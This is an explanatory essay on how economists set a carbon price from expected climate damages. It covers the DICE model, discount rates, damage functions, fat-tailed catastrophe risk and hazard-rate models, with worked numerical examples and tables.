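# Should a carbon price rise with the risk of climate catastrophe? Expected damages, integrated assessment models and unstable prices

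## How economists derive a carbon price from expected damages

A carbon price is what an emitter pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit. Economists usually derive it from the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of the damage they expect one more tonne to do. Governments have also used that figure to judge regulations. If a rule on car engines prevents a million tonnes of emissions, they count a million times the social cost of carbon as a benefit of the rule. An estimate of the social cost has to cover centuries of effects on farming, health, property and much else, and allow for the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

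### Emissions as an external cost

Carbon dioxide emissions are a standard example of an external cost, or externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal, the wages and the boiler, but the resulting warming harms people all over the world, including people not yet born, and the owner's share of that harm is too small to notice. Left alone, owners burn more coal than they would if they had to pay for the harm.

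About a century ago, the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed what is now the usual remedy, charging for the harm. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) describes two ways to do it. A government can tax each tonne, or it can issue a fixed number of permits and let emitters trade them, so that the market sets the price. Suppose a tonne does $50 of damage and the price is also $50. A firm that can avoid a tonne for $30 will do so, while one that would have to spend $80 will pay the $50 instead. Paying is also better for society in that case, since avoiding the tonne would cost more than the harm it does.

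The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018) limits the rule that the price should equal the social cost of carbon to cases where no other market failure interacts with the one caused by emissions. Metcalf and Stock cite work in which existing taxes push the best price somewhat below the social cost. Actual prices are much lower still. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the average price that emitters worldwide now face at about $6 a tonne.

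### From output to lost consumption in DICE

Economists estimate the damage with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, the climate and climate damage. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus of Yale University developed it from around 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics largely for that work. The 2023 version, which Nordhaus wrote with Lint Barrage, treats the world as one economy producing one good and runs in five-year steps.

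Economists start with a model in which labour, machinery and productivity determine how much the world produces in each period. Society divides this output between consumption and investment.

Barrage and Nordhaus calculate emissions by multiplying output by its carbon intensity, the tonnes emitted per dollar of production, which falls by 1.5% a year at first. They then subtract the share that policy has removed. In their model, eliminating all emissions would have cost 11% of world output in 2020 and would cost 2.7% by 2100.

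The oceans, soils and plants absorb some of the carbon people emit, but they absorb less as they fill, so the share that stays in the air rises with past emissions. In one comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

Temperature rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount of warming. The climate sensitivity is the warming from one doubling once the climate has fully adjusted. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 3 °C, in the middle of the range that climate scientists consider likely.

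Next comes the damage function, the formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output. In DICE the loss grows with the square of the warming. In the working paper that preceded the article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) give the formula as

share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

This comes to 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming and 12.5% at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus built the 3 °C figure from three parts: 1.6% from a synthesis of published damage studies, 1% from a study of tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse), and 0.5% that they added on their own judgement for effects the studies leave out. Because damage rises with the square of warming, going from 3.0 to 3.1 °C takes another 0.21% of output, while going from 6.0 to 6.1 °C takes 0.42%. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they fitted the curve to damage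 at up to about 4 °C of warming and that the evidence beyond that is very thin. A catastrophe would most likely happen at those higher temperatures.

Lower output reduces consumption immediately, and also later because people invest less. To find the social cost of carbon, a modeller can run the model twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions in the first year, and record how much less people consume in every later year. The modeller then adds up those losses, most of which fall on people decades or centuries from now, and expresses the total in today's money.

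### What a lost dollar is worth

A dollar matters more to someone with little than to someone with a lot. Economists write this down with a utility function, which turns a person's consumption, C, into a measure of well-being, U. The usual one is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η (the Greek letter eta) is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer and rises as they get poorer. When η is exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of C takes its place. The value of one extra dollar works out as C^(−η). With η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much to them, and cutting it to a tenth makes the dollar worth a hundred times as much. The aversion is "constant" because the starting point makes no difference: a fall from $80,000 to $40,000 has the same effect on the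 dollar's value as a fall from $8,000 to $4,000.

The same formula describes a dislike of risk. Suppose η = 2 again, and a coin toss decides whether a person's income next year is $80,000 or $20,000. The average income is $50,000, but the average utility of the two outcomes equals the utility of $32,000. The person would therefore accept a guaranteed $32,000 in place of the gamble, giving up $18,000 of average income to avoid the risk.

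Discounting uses η as well. The rule that most climate economists follow takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on it in the 1920s:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which society discounts well-being merely because it comes later. The formula includes ηg because people in a growing economy will be richer, so a dollar they lose matters less.

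The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24 for the central case in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.5, or about 2.06%, and damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $130 today. With the values in the DICE working paper, ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, the same growth gives a rate of 3.25%, and the same damage counts as $41.

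If the economy shrinks by 1% a year for the whole century, EPA's values give a discount rate of −1.04%, and $1,000 of damage at the end of the century counts as about $2,800 today. Negative rates occur in some years of EPA's simulations. They are one reason a bad future, even an unlikely one, can account for a large part of total expected damages.

The discount rate affects the result more than any other single input across the range that economists defend. Barrage and Nordhaus calculated the social cost of carbon for 2020 as $32 a tonne at a constant rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. Part of the disagreement over the rate is ethical. Ramsey thought it indefensible to give future people's well-being less weight, which would make ρ zero. The EPA instead matched its parameter values to observed interest rates. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025)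 reports a survey of economists in which the median discount rate was 2%.

A single number, η, represents both how society should trade consumption between richer and poorer generations and how people respond to risk, which is a further difficulty, particularly for catastrophe. Values between 1 and 1.45 are common for the trade-off between generations, but EPA acknowledges that some economists argue values between 2 and 10 would fit how people actually behave towards risk. Barrage and Nordhaus state that their η does not represent risk aversion, and they account for risk by adjusting the discount rate. Others use Epstein–Zin preferences, a more complicated utility function with a separate number for each purpose.

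### Expected damage and the most likely damage

Future damage could take many values, and the social cost of carbon is an expected value: each possible result multiplied by its probability, and the products added up. Invented numbers make the idea plain. Suppose that one more tonne will most likely do $40 of damage, and that the probability of this is 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases the climate passes some threshold and the same tonne does $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is

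0.99 × $40 + 0.01 × $5,000 = $89.60

The $89.60 figure is an average across possible outcomes, and no tonne does exactly that much damage. An insurer calculates the expected claim on a house in the same way, by averaging over the few houses that burn and the many that don't. A government that planned only for the most likely case would set the price at $40 and leave out more than half of the expected harm.

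Those dollars still need weighting by what they are worth to the people who lose them. If the catastrophe also halves everyone's consumption and η is 2, each dollar lost in the bad case counts as four. The expected damage rises to $39.60 + $200, or about $240, six times the most likely figure, and the probability is still only 1%. The general formula, which EPA sets out in its report, does this for every year and every possible future:

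social cost of carbon = E[ sum over years of e^(−ρt) × U′(Cₜ) × Dₜ ] / U′(C₀)

E is the expected value, Dₜ is the extra damage in year t from a tonne emitted today, and U′ is the value of an extra dollar to people at a given level of consumption. Dividing by U′(C₀), the value of an extra dollar to people today, converts the result back into money. The price is therefore higher if the damage comes mostly in futures where people are poor than if it comes mostly in futures where they are rich.

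DICE in its ordinary form has no 1% branch because, as Cai points out, it is deterministic and follows one path with one set of inputs. Economists bring chance in by extending the model or by making Monte Carlo runs. In each run, a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random and works through the whole chain once. EPA made 10,000 such runs. The resulting distributions had long upper tails because a tonne did far more damage than usual in a few runs, and those runs raised the average.

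In the invented example, raising the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2% adds about $50 to the unweighted carbon price and about $200 to the weighted one. This assumes that an extra tonne does more damage in the bad case because it makes the catastrophe more likely or worse. If the catastrophe would happen whatever emitters did, a higher chance of it would give much less reason to raise the price. The size of the increase also depends on the 1% probability and the $5,000 damage figure, and nobody has measured either for the real climate.

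### Uncertain prices and unstable prices

Uncertain inputs can produce a wide range of carbon prices and still give a well-defined average. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert and colleagues (2022) estimated an average of $185 a tonne, with 90% of their results between $44 and $413. A second team using the same inputs and enough runs should get a similar average. Nordhaus had earlier run the 2016 version of DICE with 3,125 combinations of five uncertain inputs. The average price for 2015 was $32.50, against $29.50 with his best guesses, so uncertainty greatly widened the range but barely raised the price. However, this is limited evidence that uncertainty has little effect on the price, because he gave each input only five values, one for each fifth of its distribution, and few combinations can have come near the extremes.

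American officials have more than once treated a wide range as a reason to use no figure at all. The highway safety agency did so when it set fuel economy standards in 2006, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025) to avoid putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in nearly all cases, because the uncertainties "are too great". This is a poor argument if the price is merely uncertain. An agency that leaves the damage out is in effect using a value of zero, which is outside a range of $44 to $413.

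The objection has more force against an unstable price, one that keeps moving when the analyst changes an arbitrary choice, such as how extreme an outcome to include or how many runs to average. The price in the two-outcome example becomes unstable if worse catastrophes are added, each ten times less likely and ten times as damaging as the one before. The first addition, a 0.1% chance that the tonne does $50,000 of damage, adds $50 and takes the price from about $90 to about $140. The next takes it to about $190. There is always a rarer and worse case to add, so the price depends on where the analyst stops. If each tenfold fall in probability brought only a fivefold rise in damage, the catastrophes, starting with the original one, would contribute $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, and the price would level off at about $140 as more were added.

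Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes shrinks slowly enough as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2013) argues in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* that an analyst can always get a finite price in this case by ignoring outcomes beyond some cut-off, but the price then depends on the cut-off. The number of Monte Carlo runs can have the same effect even if no one chooses a cut-off. A thousand runs will almost certainly miss an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000, whereas ten million runs will include it about a hundred times.

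## How catastrophe is written into DICE and what it does to the price

DICE follows a single path, so it cannot have one branch in which a catastrophe happens and another in which it doesn't. Nordhaus instead represented the risk as a certain loss. He estimated how much output people would give up to eliminate the risk and added that amount to the damage function, alongside ordinary losses such as poorer harvests. A catastrophe therefore never happens in DICE, but the risk of one makes people slightly poorer every year, as an insurance premium would.

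### From a gamble to a certain loss

The certainty equivalent of a risky loss is the certain loss that would be just as bad. Suppose, for illustration, that warming has a 5% chance of destroying 30% of world output. The expected loss is 1.5% of output, but the certainty equivalent is 2.1% if relative risk aversion is 2 and 3.0% if it is 4.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, Nordhaus asked a small group of economists and scientists in the early 1990s how likely warming was to permanently cut world income by a quarter. Their answers varied widely, and Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) report in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* that a noticeable minority foresaw an enormous catastrophe. Nordhaus reduced the answers to one figure for each level of warming and later raised those figures as climate projections got worse.

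In the 2007 version of DICE, the catastrophe term reduced output by 1.2% at 2.5 °C of warming and by 4.7% at 6 °C. Total damage at 2.5 °C was 1.77% of output, after Nordhaus subtracted benefits such as people's enjoyment of warmer weather, so most of it came from the catastrophe term. Ackerman and colleagues call that term a guess, since there is very little evidence on either the probability of a catastrophe or its size.

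The PAGE model, which Nicholas Stern's team used for the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, treats catastrophe as a chance event, whereas DICE averages it into expected damages. In PAGE, the catastrophe becomes possible once warming passes a threshold and grows more likely as warming continues. Its size, like that of the catastrophe in DICE, came from Nordhaus's work. In a Monte Carlo analysis, some runs include the catastrophe and others don't, so the modeller can see how poor people become in the bad runs and weight their losses accordingly.

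Nordhaus dropped the separate catastrophe term in 2013 and raised his estimate of ordinary damage by 25% to cover everything the published studies left out, including catastrophes. The 2023 version again has a separate figure for tipping points, a loss of 1% of output at 3 °C. This loss grows with the square of the warming, like the rest of the damage, so it is 0.25% of output at 1.5 °C and 4% at 6 °C. It rises smoothly, although people usually use "tipping point" to mean a jump. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their formula does not reflect concerns about damage that sets in at a threshold.

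### Prices in the 2023 version

These are the social costs of carbon that Barrage and Nordhaus calculated for a tonne emitted in each of three years, in 2019 dollars:

| Scenario | 2020 | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | $66 | $78 | $175 |
| Policy that maximises well-being in the model | $50 | $59 | $125 |
| The same, with warming kept below 2 °C | $76 | $89 | $213 |
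| The same, with damage about three times as high and no temperature limit | $124 | $146 | $281 |

The price is lower under the best policy than under current policies because the world warms less, so an extra tonne does less harm. The price has also risen a lot between versions of DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus reran the original 1992 model and got $18, also in 2019 dollars.

The price rises roughly in proportion to the damage at any given temperature, so the $66 can be divided by source of damage. About $34 reflects the published damage studies, $21 the tipping points and $11 the modellers' judgement. Doubling the tipping-point loss would add about another $21. That is a moderate increase for a risk that many people regard as the main reason to worry about climate change. It is moderate because, in DICE, a 1% loss at 3 °C has the same effect on the price whether it represents a certain small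 loss or a small chance of a ruinous one.

A strict temperature limit is another way to put catastrophe into DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that keeping warming below 2 °C at any cost is equivalent to using a damage function that turns sharply upwards at 2 °C. The carbon price for 2020 is $76 under that limit. Under a 1.5 °C limit it is $3,557, because the world could meet the tighter limit only through a collapse in output or an implausibly fast cut in emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus call this scenario infeasible, and nobody proposes the figure as a tax. But lowering the limit by half a degree multiplies the price by almost fifty, which shows how sensitive the price becomes once a model contains a sharp threshold.

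### Steeper damage functions

The other way to make a model take catastrophe seriously is to bend the damage curve upwards at high temperatures. In 2012 Weitzman proposed

share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

where T is warming in °C. The squared term makes the curve resemble earlier versions of DICE at low temperatures. The last term is tiny at 2 °C but grows so fast that output halves at 6 °C.

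The table compares this with DICE-2023 and three other functions. One is the higher damage function in the last row of the price table, which Barrage and Nordhaus took from a review of damage studies by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. In it, 9% of output is lost at 3 °C. The other two come from an experiment by Ackerman and colleagues, who kept the 2007 formula but raised warming to the third or fourth power instead of squaring it.

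| Damage function | Loss at 2 °C | Loss at 4 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Howard and Sterner, as used by Barrage and Nordhaus | 4% | 16% | 36% |
| Weitzman, 2012 | 1.0% | 8.9% | 50% |
| DICE-2007 with exponent 3 | 2.2% | 15% | 38% |
| DICE-2007 with exponent 4 | 4.3% | 42% | 79% |

At 2 °C Weitzman's curve is slightly below that of DICE-2023, and at 6 °C it is four times as high. In 2020 the world had warmed by only about 1.25 °C, so we can hardly tell the two curves apart from past experience. Weitzman's assumption that 6 °C of warming would halve output is his judgement of how bad such a world would be, not a measurement.

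The carbon price depends on the slope of the damage curve, which shows how much damage the small amount of warming from an extra tonne does. Between 6.0 and 6.1 °C, Weitzman's function takes away another 2.6% of output, about six times as much as DICE-2023 does. That difference affects the price only if warming gets that far. Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100, where the two curves are still fairly close. On DICE's single path, Weitzman's function therefore affects the price mainly through damage in the following century. Its effect is much larger if the model also allows for a high climate sensitivity.

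### Additive and multiplicative damages

Besides choosing how steeply damage rises, modellers have to decide what warming reduces. In DICE damage is multiplicative, meaning that warming removes a percentage of output, however large output is. In the additive alternative that Weitzman and others have explored, warming subtracts directly from well-being, by the same amount whether people are rich or poor. The multiplicative form suits losses of output, while the additive form suits harms that money can't make good, such as the loss of a species or perhaps of a homeland.

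Suppose a certain amount of warming would do harm worth 3% of consumption, or $600, to someone who consumes $20,000 a year today. Suppose also that the same warming comes a century later, when people consume $80,000, and that there is no discounting for time itself. With multiplicative damage, the loss is 3% of $80,000, or $2,400. But if η is 2, a dollar is worth only a sixteenth as much to someone four times as rich, so the loss counts as $150 today. With additive damage, the harm to well-being is the same as it would be now, so it still counts as $600. The additive figure is larger by a factor of (future consumption / present consumption)^(η−1), which is 4 here. With the η of 1.5 in DICE it would be 2, and with η = 1 the two figures would be equal.

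Additive damage therefore raises the carbon price as long as people get richer, but lowers it if a catastrophe leaves them poorer. Suppose consumption falls to $5,000. A 3% loss is then $150, and each dollar is worth sixteen times as much as today, so multiplicative damage counts as $2,400, while additive damage still counts as $600. Which assumption is more cautious therefore depends on whether the modeller expects continued growth or fears collapse.

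The same question, whether the harm comes when people are rich or when they are poor, also affects the discount rate in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus treat spending on emission cuts as an investment, and their "climate beta" measures how far its return moves with the economy. A beta of 0 means no connection, and a beta of 1 means that emission cuts are as risky as the average investment. They chose 0.5, so they add half of a 5% risk premium to a safe return of 2%. This gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5%, which declines over time. With a constant rate of 2%, which leaves out the premium, they got a price of $176 for 2020, against $50 in their main case.

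A positive beta makes sense if rapid growth causes both high incomes and high emissions. When Nordhaus ran the 2007 version of DICE with 100 random sets of inputs, the runs with more warming had higher incomes. Ackerman and colleagues explain that he had allowed for more uncertainty about growth than about the climate, and that damage in the model was too mild to reverse the link. If a catastrophe were severe enough to impoverish people, cutting emissions would, like fire insurance, be most valuable when people were poorest. The beta adjustment should then lower the discount rate and raise the carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for their beta is thin.

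### What it takes to make DICE collapse

Ackerman and colleagues wanted to know which inputs would make the 2007 version of DICE produce an economic disaster. They varied the climate sensitivity and the exponent in the damage function, and kept Nordhaus's discount rate. They also removed the model's temperature ceiling and minimum capital stock, both of which would have ruled out extreme results.

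They fitted a distribution for climate sensitivity to estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and to Weitzman's guesses about the extremes. The middle value was 3 °C, with a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. They let the exponent range from 1 to 5, with 2 as the most likely value. They then sampled up to 500,000 pairs of values and recorded the lowest consumption per person over six centuries without further climate policy.

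Using random inputs hardly changed the averages. In the standard model, the lowest consumption per person is $6,620 a year, the model's starting value, because people only get richer after that. With random inputs, the lowest consumption averaged $6,610, and the best policy eliminated emissions after about 180 years on average instead of 200.

The averages hid cases in which the economy collapsed. These required both a high damage exponent and a high climate sensitivity. With an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its starting level, even at a sensitivity of almost 10 °C. With an exponent of 4, it began to fall at a sensitivity about midway between 3 °C and 10 °C, and with an exponent of 5, it fell throughout that range. At a sensitivity of 10 °C, the best policy would take more than a century to end emissions with an exponent of 2, but would end them within 30 years with an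 exponent of 4 or 5.

Nobody knows the right exponent. Ackerman and colleagues call their own distribution for it arbitrary and "fact-free", and say the same of other people's. They found no clear explanation in Nordhaus's documentation for his choice of 2. The collapse is therefore hard to dismiss as improbable, because its probability depends on a distribution that nobody can defend.

Their method exaggerates the case for high exponents, though, because it raises the exponent without changing the coefficient, which increases damage at every temperature above 1 °C. At 2.5 °C, where Nordhaus had estimated a loss of 1.77%, an exponent of 4 gives 10% and an exponent of 5 gives 22%. Weitzman's curve is a fairer test of how much the extremes matter, because it has a catastrophe at 6 °C without assuming heavy losses at 2 °C.

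### How high the price can go

Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, went further by changing DICE in three ways. They used steeper damage functions, partly because the quadratic one implausibly requires 18 °C of warming to halve output. They also allowed for high climate sensitivities and let warming harm the economy's ability to grow. They kept Nordhaus's usual discounting, with ρ at 1.5% and η at 1.5, so that a low discount rate could not explain the result.

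In ordinary DICE, damage in one year reduces that year's output but leaves the next year's machinery and know-how almost untouched, except that people have a little less to invest. Most growth comes from productivity improvements that the modeller sets in advance, and warming does not slow them. Dietz and Stern built two versions in which warming can slow growth. In one, part of the damage destroys capital directly. Firms in that version also learn by investing, and what one firm learns benefits the others, so destroying capital also reduces the economy's knowledge. A loss in one decade then makes every later decade poorer.

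With these changes, Dietz and Stern put the best carbon price for 2015 at between $32 and $103 a tonne, in 2012 dollars, rising to between $82 and $260 by 2035. The higher figures don't require a sudden catastrophe. They argue that the 3.5 or 4 °C of warming expected in about a century under existing trends could itself be extremely damaging.

Ackerman and Stanton's *Climate Risks and Carbon Prices*, a report for the E3 Network of environmental policy economists, gives much higher estimates. All of them exceed $21, the US government's central estimate at the time for a tonne emitted in 2010. The highest are $893 for 2010 and $1,550 for 2050, in 2007 dollars. These combine a high climate sensitivity and a steep damage function with a low discount rate, so they don't isolate the effect of catastrophe on the price. Discounting explains much of the gap between $893 and Dietz and Stern's $103.

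### Can a modeller get any price at all?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, took results like these as a reason to give up on the models. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, argues that modellers have so much freedom in choosing inputs that the models can produce almost any result. His main example is that Nordhaus arrived at a price of about $20 or less in 2008, while Stern's review implied more than $200. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2 to match market data, and Stern set ρ close to zero and η at 1 on ethical grounds. Pindyck says each would have reached roughly the other's price with the other's inputs.

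Pindyck is harsher about damage functions than about climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is uncertain, but scientists have evidence about it. For damage, he writes, economists have neither a theory that determines the shape of the curve nor data to fix its parameters. Modellers typically choose parameters that give a loss of 1% or 2% of output at 2 °C, and of 2% to 4% at 3 or 4 °C, because those figures match common opinion. Nordhaus supported his figures by citing the UN panel's statement that 4 °C of warming could cost 1% to 5% of output, but the panel had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models. Pindyck also thinks warming probably reduces the growth rate of output more than its level, and cites studies of more than a hundred countries.

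Pindyck therefore concludes that the models are no use for assessing catastrophe, which he considers the most important influence on the price. He thinks it is meaningless to apply a formula that modellers chose to fit 2 or 3 °C of warming to 5 or 7 °C. He would rather ask experts directly which catastrophes are plausible and how probable they are. He does not think the price should be zero in the meantime, and he is open to starting with a tax at about the government's figure.

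The charge is strongest for high temperatures, as the damage table shows, and somewhat overstated for ordinary levels of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus compared their results with those of several other recent models and found them surprisingly close once the discount rate was the same. At 2%, they estimated $176 a tonne in 2019 dollars, and *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates $185 in 2020 dollars. A modeller can still change the price a lot by choosing a different discount rate, but that choice is explicit and governments can settle it through policy. The shape of the damage function at 6 °C is an empirical claim, and agreement between models does little to confirm it when they rely on evidence from milder warming.

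Metcalf and Stock wrote partly in reply to Pindyck. They start from a government agency's need for a number and a range that it can defend in court and revise as knowledge improves. They judge each method of producing these by whether it uses the best available science, others can follow and repeat it, experts review and update it, it guides further research, and it is free of arbitrariness and political pressure. The American government's procedure at the time met these criteria fairly well. Officials ran three models, including DICE, with 10,000 draws of the climate sensitivity for each of five economic scenarios, and published the method. Metcalf and Stock argue that a panel of experts without the models would do worse, because nobody could check how they had reached their figure. They also find it odd to let experts use a spreadsheet but not DICE.

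Metcalf and Stock concede most of Pindyck's point about catastrophe. The government's procedure did not explicitly include one. To reflect severe risks, officials also reported the 95th percentile of their results, which was about three times the average, but that figure came from combining high climate sensitivities with ordinary damage functions. Metcalf and Stock say those functions don't adequately represent mass extinctions or the land that would be lost if the Greenland ice sheet melted. They accept that the models can't deal with such events without much more research. They defend the models on the grounds that ordinary warming will also do serious harm, and that new data are steadily improving the estimates of that harm.

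### Damage estimates since 2024

Metcalf and Stock expected better data to bring firmer damage estimates. Since then the estimates have mostly risen, without converging. Barrage and Nordhaus made damage at a given temperature almost twice as high in DICE-2023 as in the 2016 version, partly because newer studies raised the component based on published research by about a third.

Economists who work from historical data on temperature and output have reported far larger losses. In a 2024 working paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one extra degree of global warming lowers world output by 12%, and put the social cost of carbon at more than $1,000 a tonne. Earlier researchers had mostly compared hot and cool years within individual countries. Bilal and Känzig used changes in the average temperature of the whole planet, which they found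 to be more closely tied to extreme weather. If they are right, the price should be several times higher than in DICE even without a catastrophe term. But they inferred the effect of lasting warming from temporary swings of a few tenths of a degree, and the world may adapt to lasting warming in ways it doesn't adapt to a single hot year.

Another prominent estimate has been withdrawn. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. Using data on more than 1,600 regions, they estimated that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19% by about 2050, whatever happened to future emissions. In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan. Without that country's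 data, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The Potsdam team corrected the data and changed its method, which gave a mid-century loss of about 17% with a wider margin of error. It decided that the changes were too large for a correction and retracted the article in December 2025.

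## The level of risk and the risk added by one more tonne

A carbon price charges an emitter for the expected damage from one more tonne. A very likely catastrophe can therefore add almost nothing to the price if emissions hardly affect its probability, while a very unlikely one can add a great deal if each tonne makes it noticeably more likely.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, nearly nine years of world output, and that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would make it two percentage points more likely. The expected cost of those emissions is 2% of $1,000 trillion, which is $20 trillion, or $20 a tonne. The figure is the same whether the probability rises from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 12%. If the same emissions raised it only from 10% to 10.1%, the catastrophe part of the price would be $1 a tonne, although a 10% risk is much worse than a 1% risk. To set a price,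 a government therefore needs to know how much further emissions would raise the probability of a catastrophe, as well as how likely one is.

### From a hazard rate to a price

The example treats the catastrophe as a single gamble, but a real one could happen in any year. Economists describe such a risk by its hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. If the hazard rate stays at 1%, the average wait is 100 years, and the chance of getting through a century without the catastrophe is about 37%. The marginal hazard is how much one more tonne of emissions adds to the hazard rate.

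*Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018) derives a carbon price from a hazard rate that rises with the amount of carbon in the air. The price is the increase in the hazard rate from one more tonne, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe and added up over the years in which the tonne raises the rate.

In each year that a tonne stays in the air, it adds m to the hazard rate. If the catastrophe would cost L, the tonne does m × L of expected damage that year. Later years count for less. People discount the future at a rate r (less any growth in the size of the loss), and the carbon gradually leaves the air at a rate d. The catastrophe may also have happened already, in which case the tonne can no longer cause it, and the chance that it has not happened shrinks every year by the hazard rate, h. If these numbers stay constant,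 the total is

price = m × L / (r + d + h)

Suppose 1,000 billion tonnes add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and L is again $1,000 trillion. Each tonne then causes $1 of expected damage a year. If r is 2% and d is 0.3%, the price is $30 when the hazard rate is 1% and $8 when it is 10%. A higher hazard rate therefore lowers the price if the hazard added by each tonne stays the same.

The loss also shrinks as the hazard rate rises. A catastrophe that takes away $20 trillion a year for ever costs $1,000 trillion at a 2% discount rate. But if the same catastrophe would probably happen later anyway, its happening now adds only the damage from the years in between. The loss is then $20 trillion divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate (r + h), which is $667 trillion at a hazard rate of 1% and $167 trillion at 10%. The price falls to $20 at the 1% hazard rate and to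 about $1.40 at 10%. The formula also assumes a finite loss, which Weitzman questions.

If emissions have no effect on the hazard rate, m is zero and so is the price. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw modelled this case for a catastrophe that permanently cuts the economy's productivity by 20%, leaving ordinary climate damage aside. The risk still gives people a reason to save more, as a buffer against the loss. In the model, the capital stock settles at $472 trillion, compared with $392 trillion if everyone ignores the risk. More capital means more fuel is burned, and the amount of carbon in the air ends up 6% higher.

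They then let the hazard rate rise from 2.5% a year at the starting level of carbon to 6.7% at twice that level, which they equate with another 3 °C of warming. If the hazard rate rises in a straight line, the price settles at $22 a tonne. If it rises quadratically, slowly at first and then faster, the price settles at $57. The higher price goes with the lower risk, because people cut emissions more and the hazard rate settles at 3.8% a year instead of 6.5%. The marginal hazard at those two points differs by only about a tenth. Most of the gap in price is because at 6.5% a year the catastrophe is likely to come soon whatever anyone does.

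These hazard rates are illustrative and severe. If the annual rate rose from 2.5% to 6.7% over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe within that time would be about 90%.

### Three parts of the price

Once the model includes ordinary climate damage again, the carbon price has three parts, which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call conventional, risk-averting and raising-the-stakes. The conventional part is the ordinary damage that a tonne does before any catastrophe. The risk-averting part is the marginal hazard times the loss, as in the formula above. The raising-the-stakes part exists because the catastrophe may happen anyway, and the tonne will still be in the air afterwards, doing ordinary damage to people who have become poorer.

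The table gives the price in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, after the economy has settled but before the catastrophe strikes. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the price | No catastrophe risk | Straight-line hazard | Quadratic hazard | Quadratic hazard, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | 15.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Averting the risk | 0 | 35.0 | 51.9 | 54.8 |
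| Raising the stakes | 0 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| Total | 15.4 | 54.8 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

Ordinary damage seems to fall by 45% to 72% when the risk of catastrophe is included, mostly because the table counts damage after the catastrophe under "raising the stakes" instead. The two rows together total $18 to $20 in all three cases with risk, slightly more than the $15.40 without it. Nearly all of the increase in the price therefore comes from averting the risk.

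The part of the price that comes from averting the risk is also the most sensitive to the size of the catastrophe. With the quadratic hazard, it drops from $52 to $24 if productivity falls by 10% instead of 20%, while the raising-the-stakes part hardly changes. The averting-the-risk part nearly disappears if the economy can recover. When the catastrophe destroys a fifth of the capital stock, which people can rebuild, this part is only $2.50 of a total price of $18.50. When the catastrophe is a sudden 20% rise in the carbon in the air, which fades with time, the total price is $16.90.

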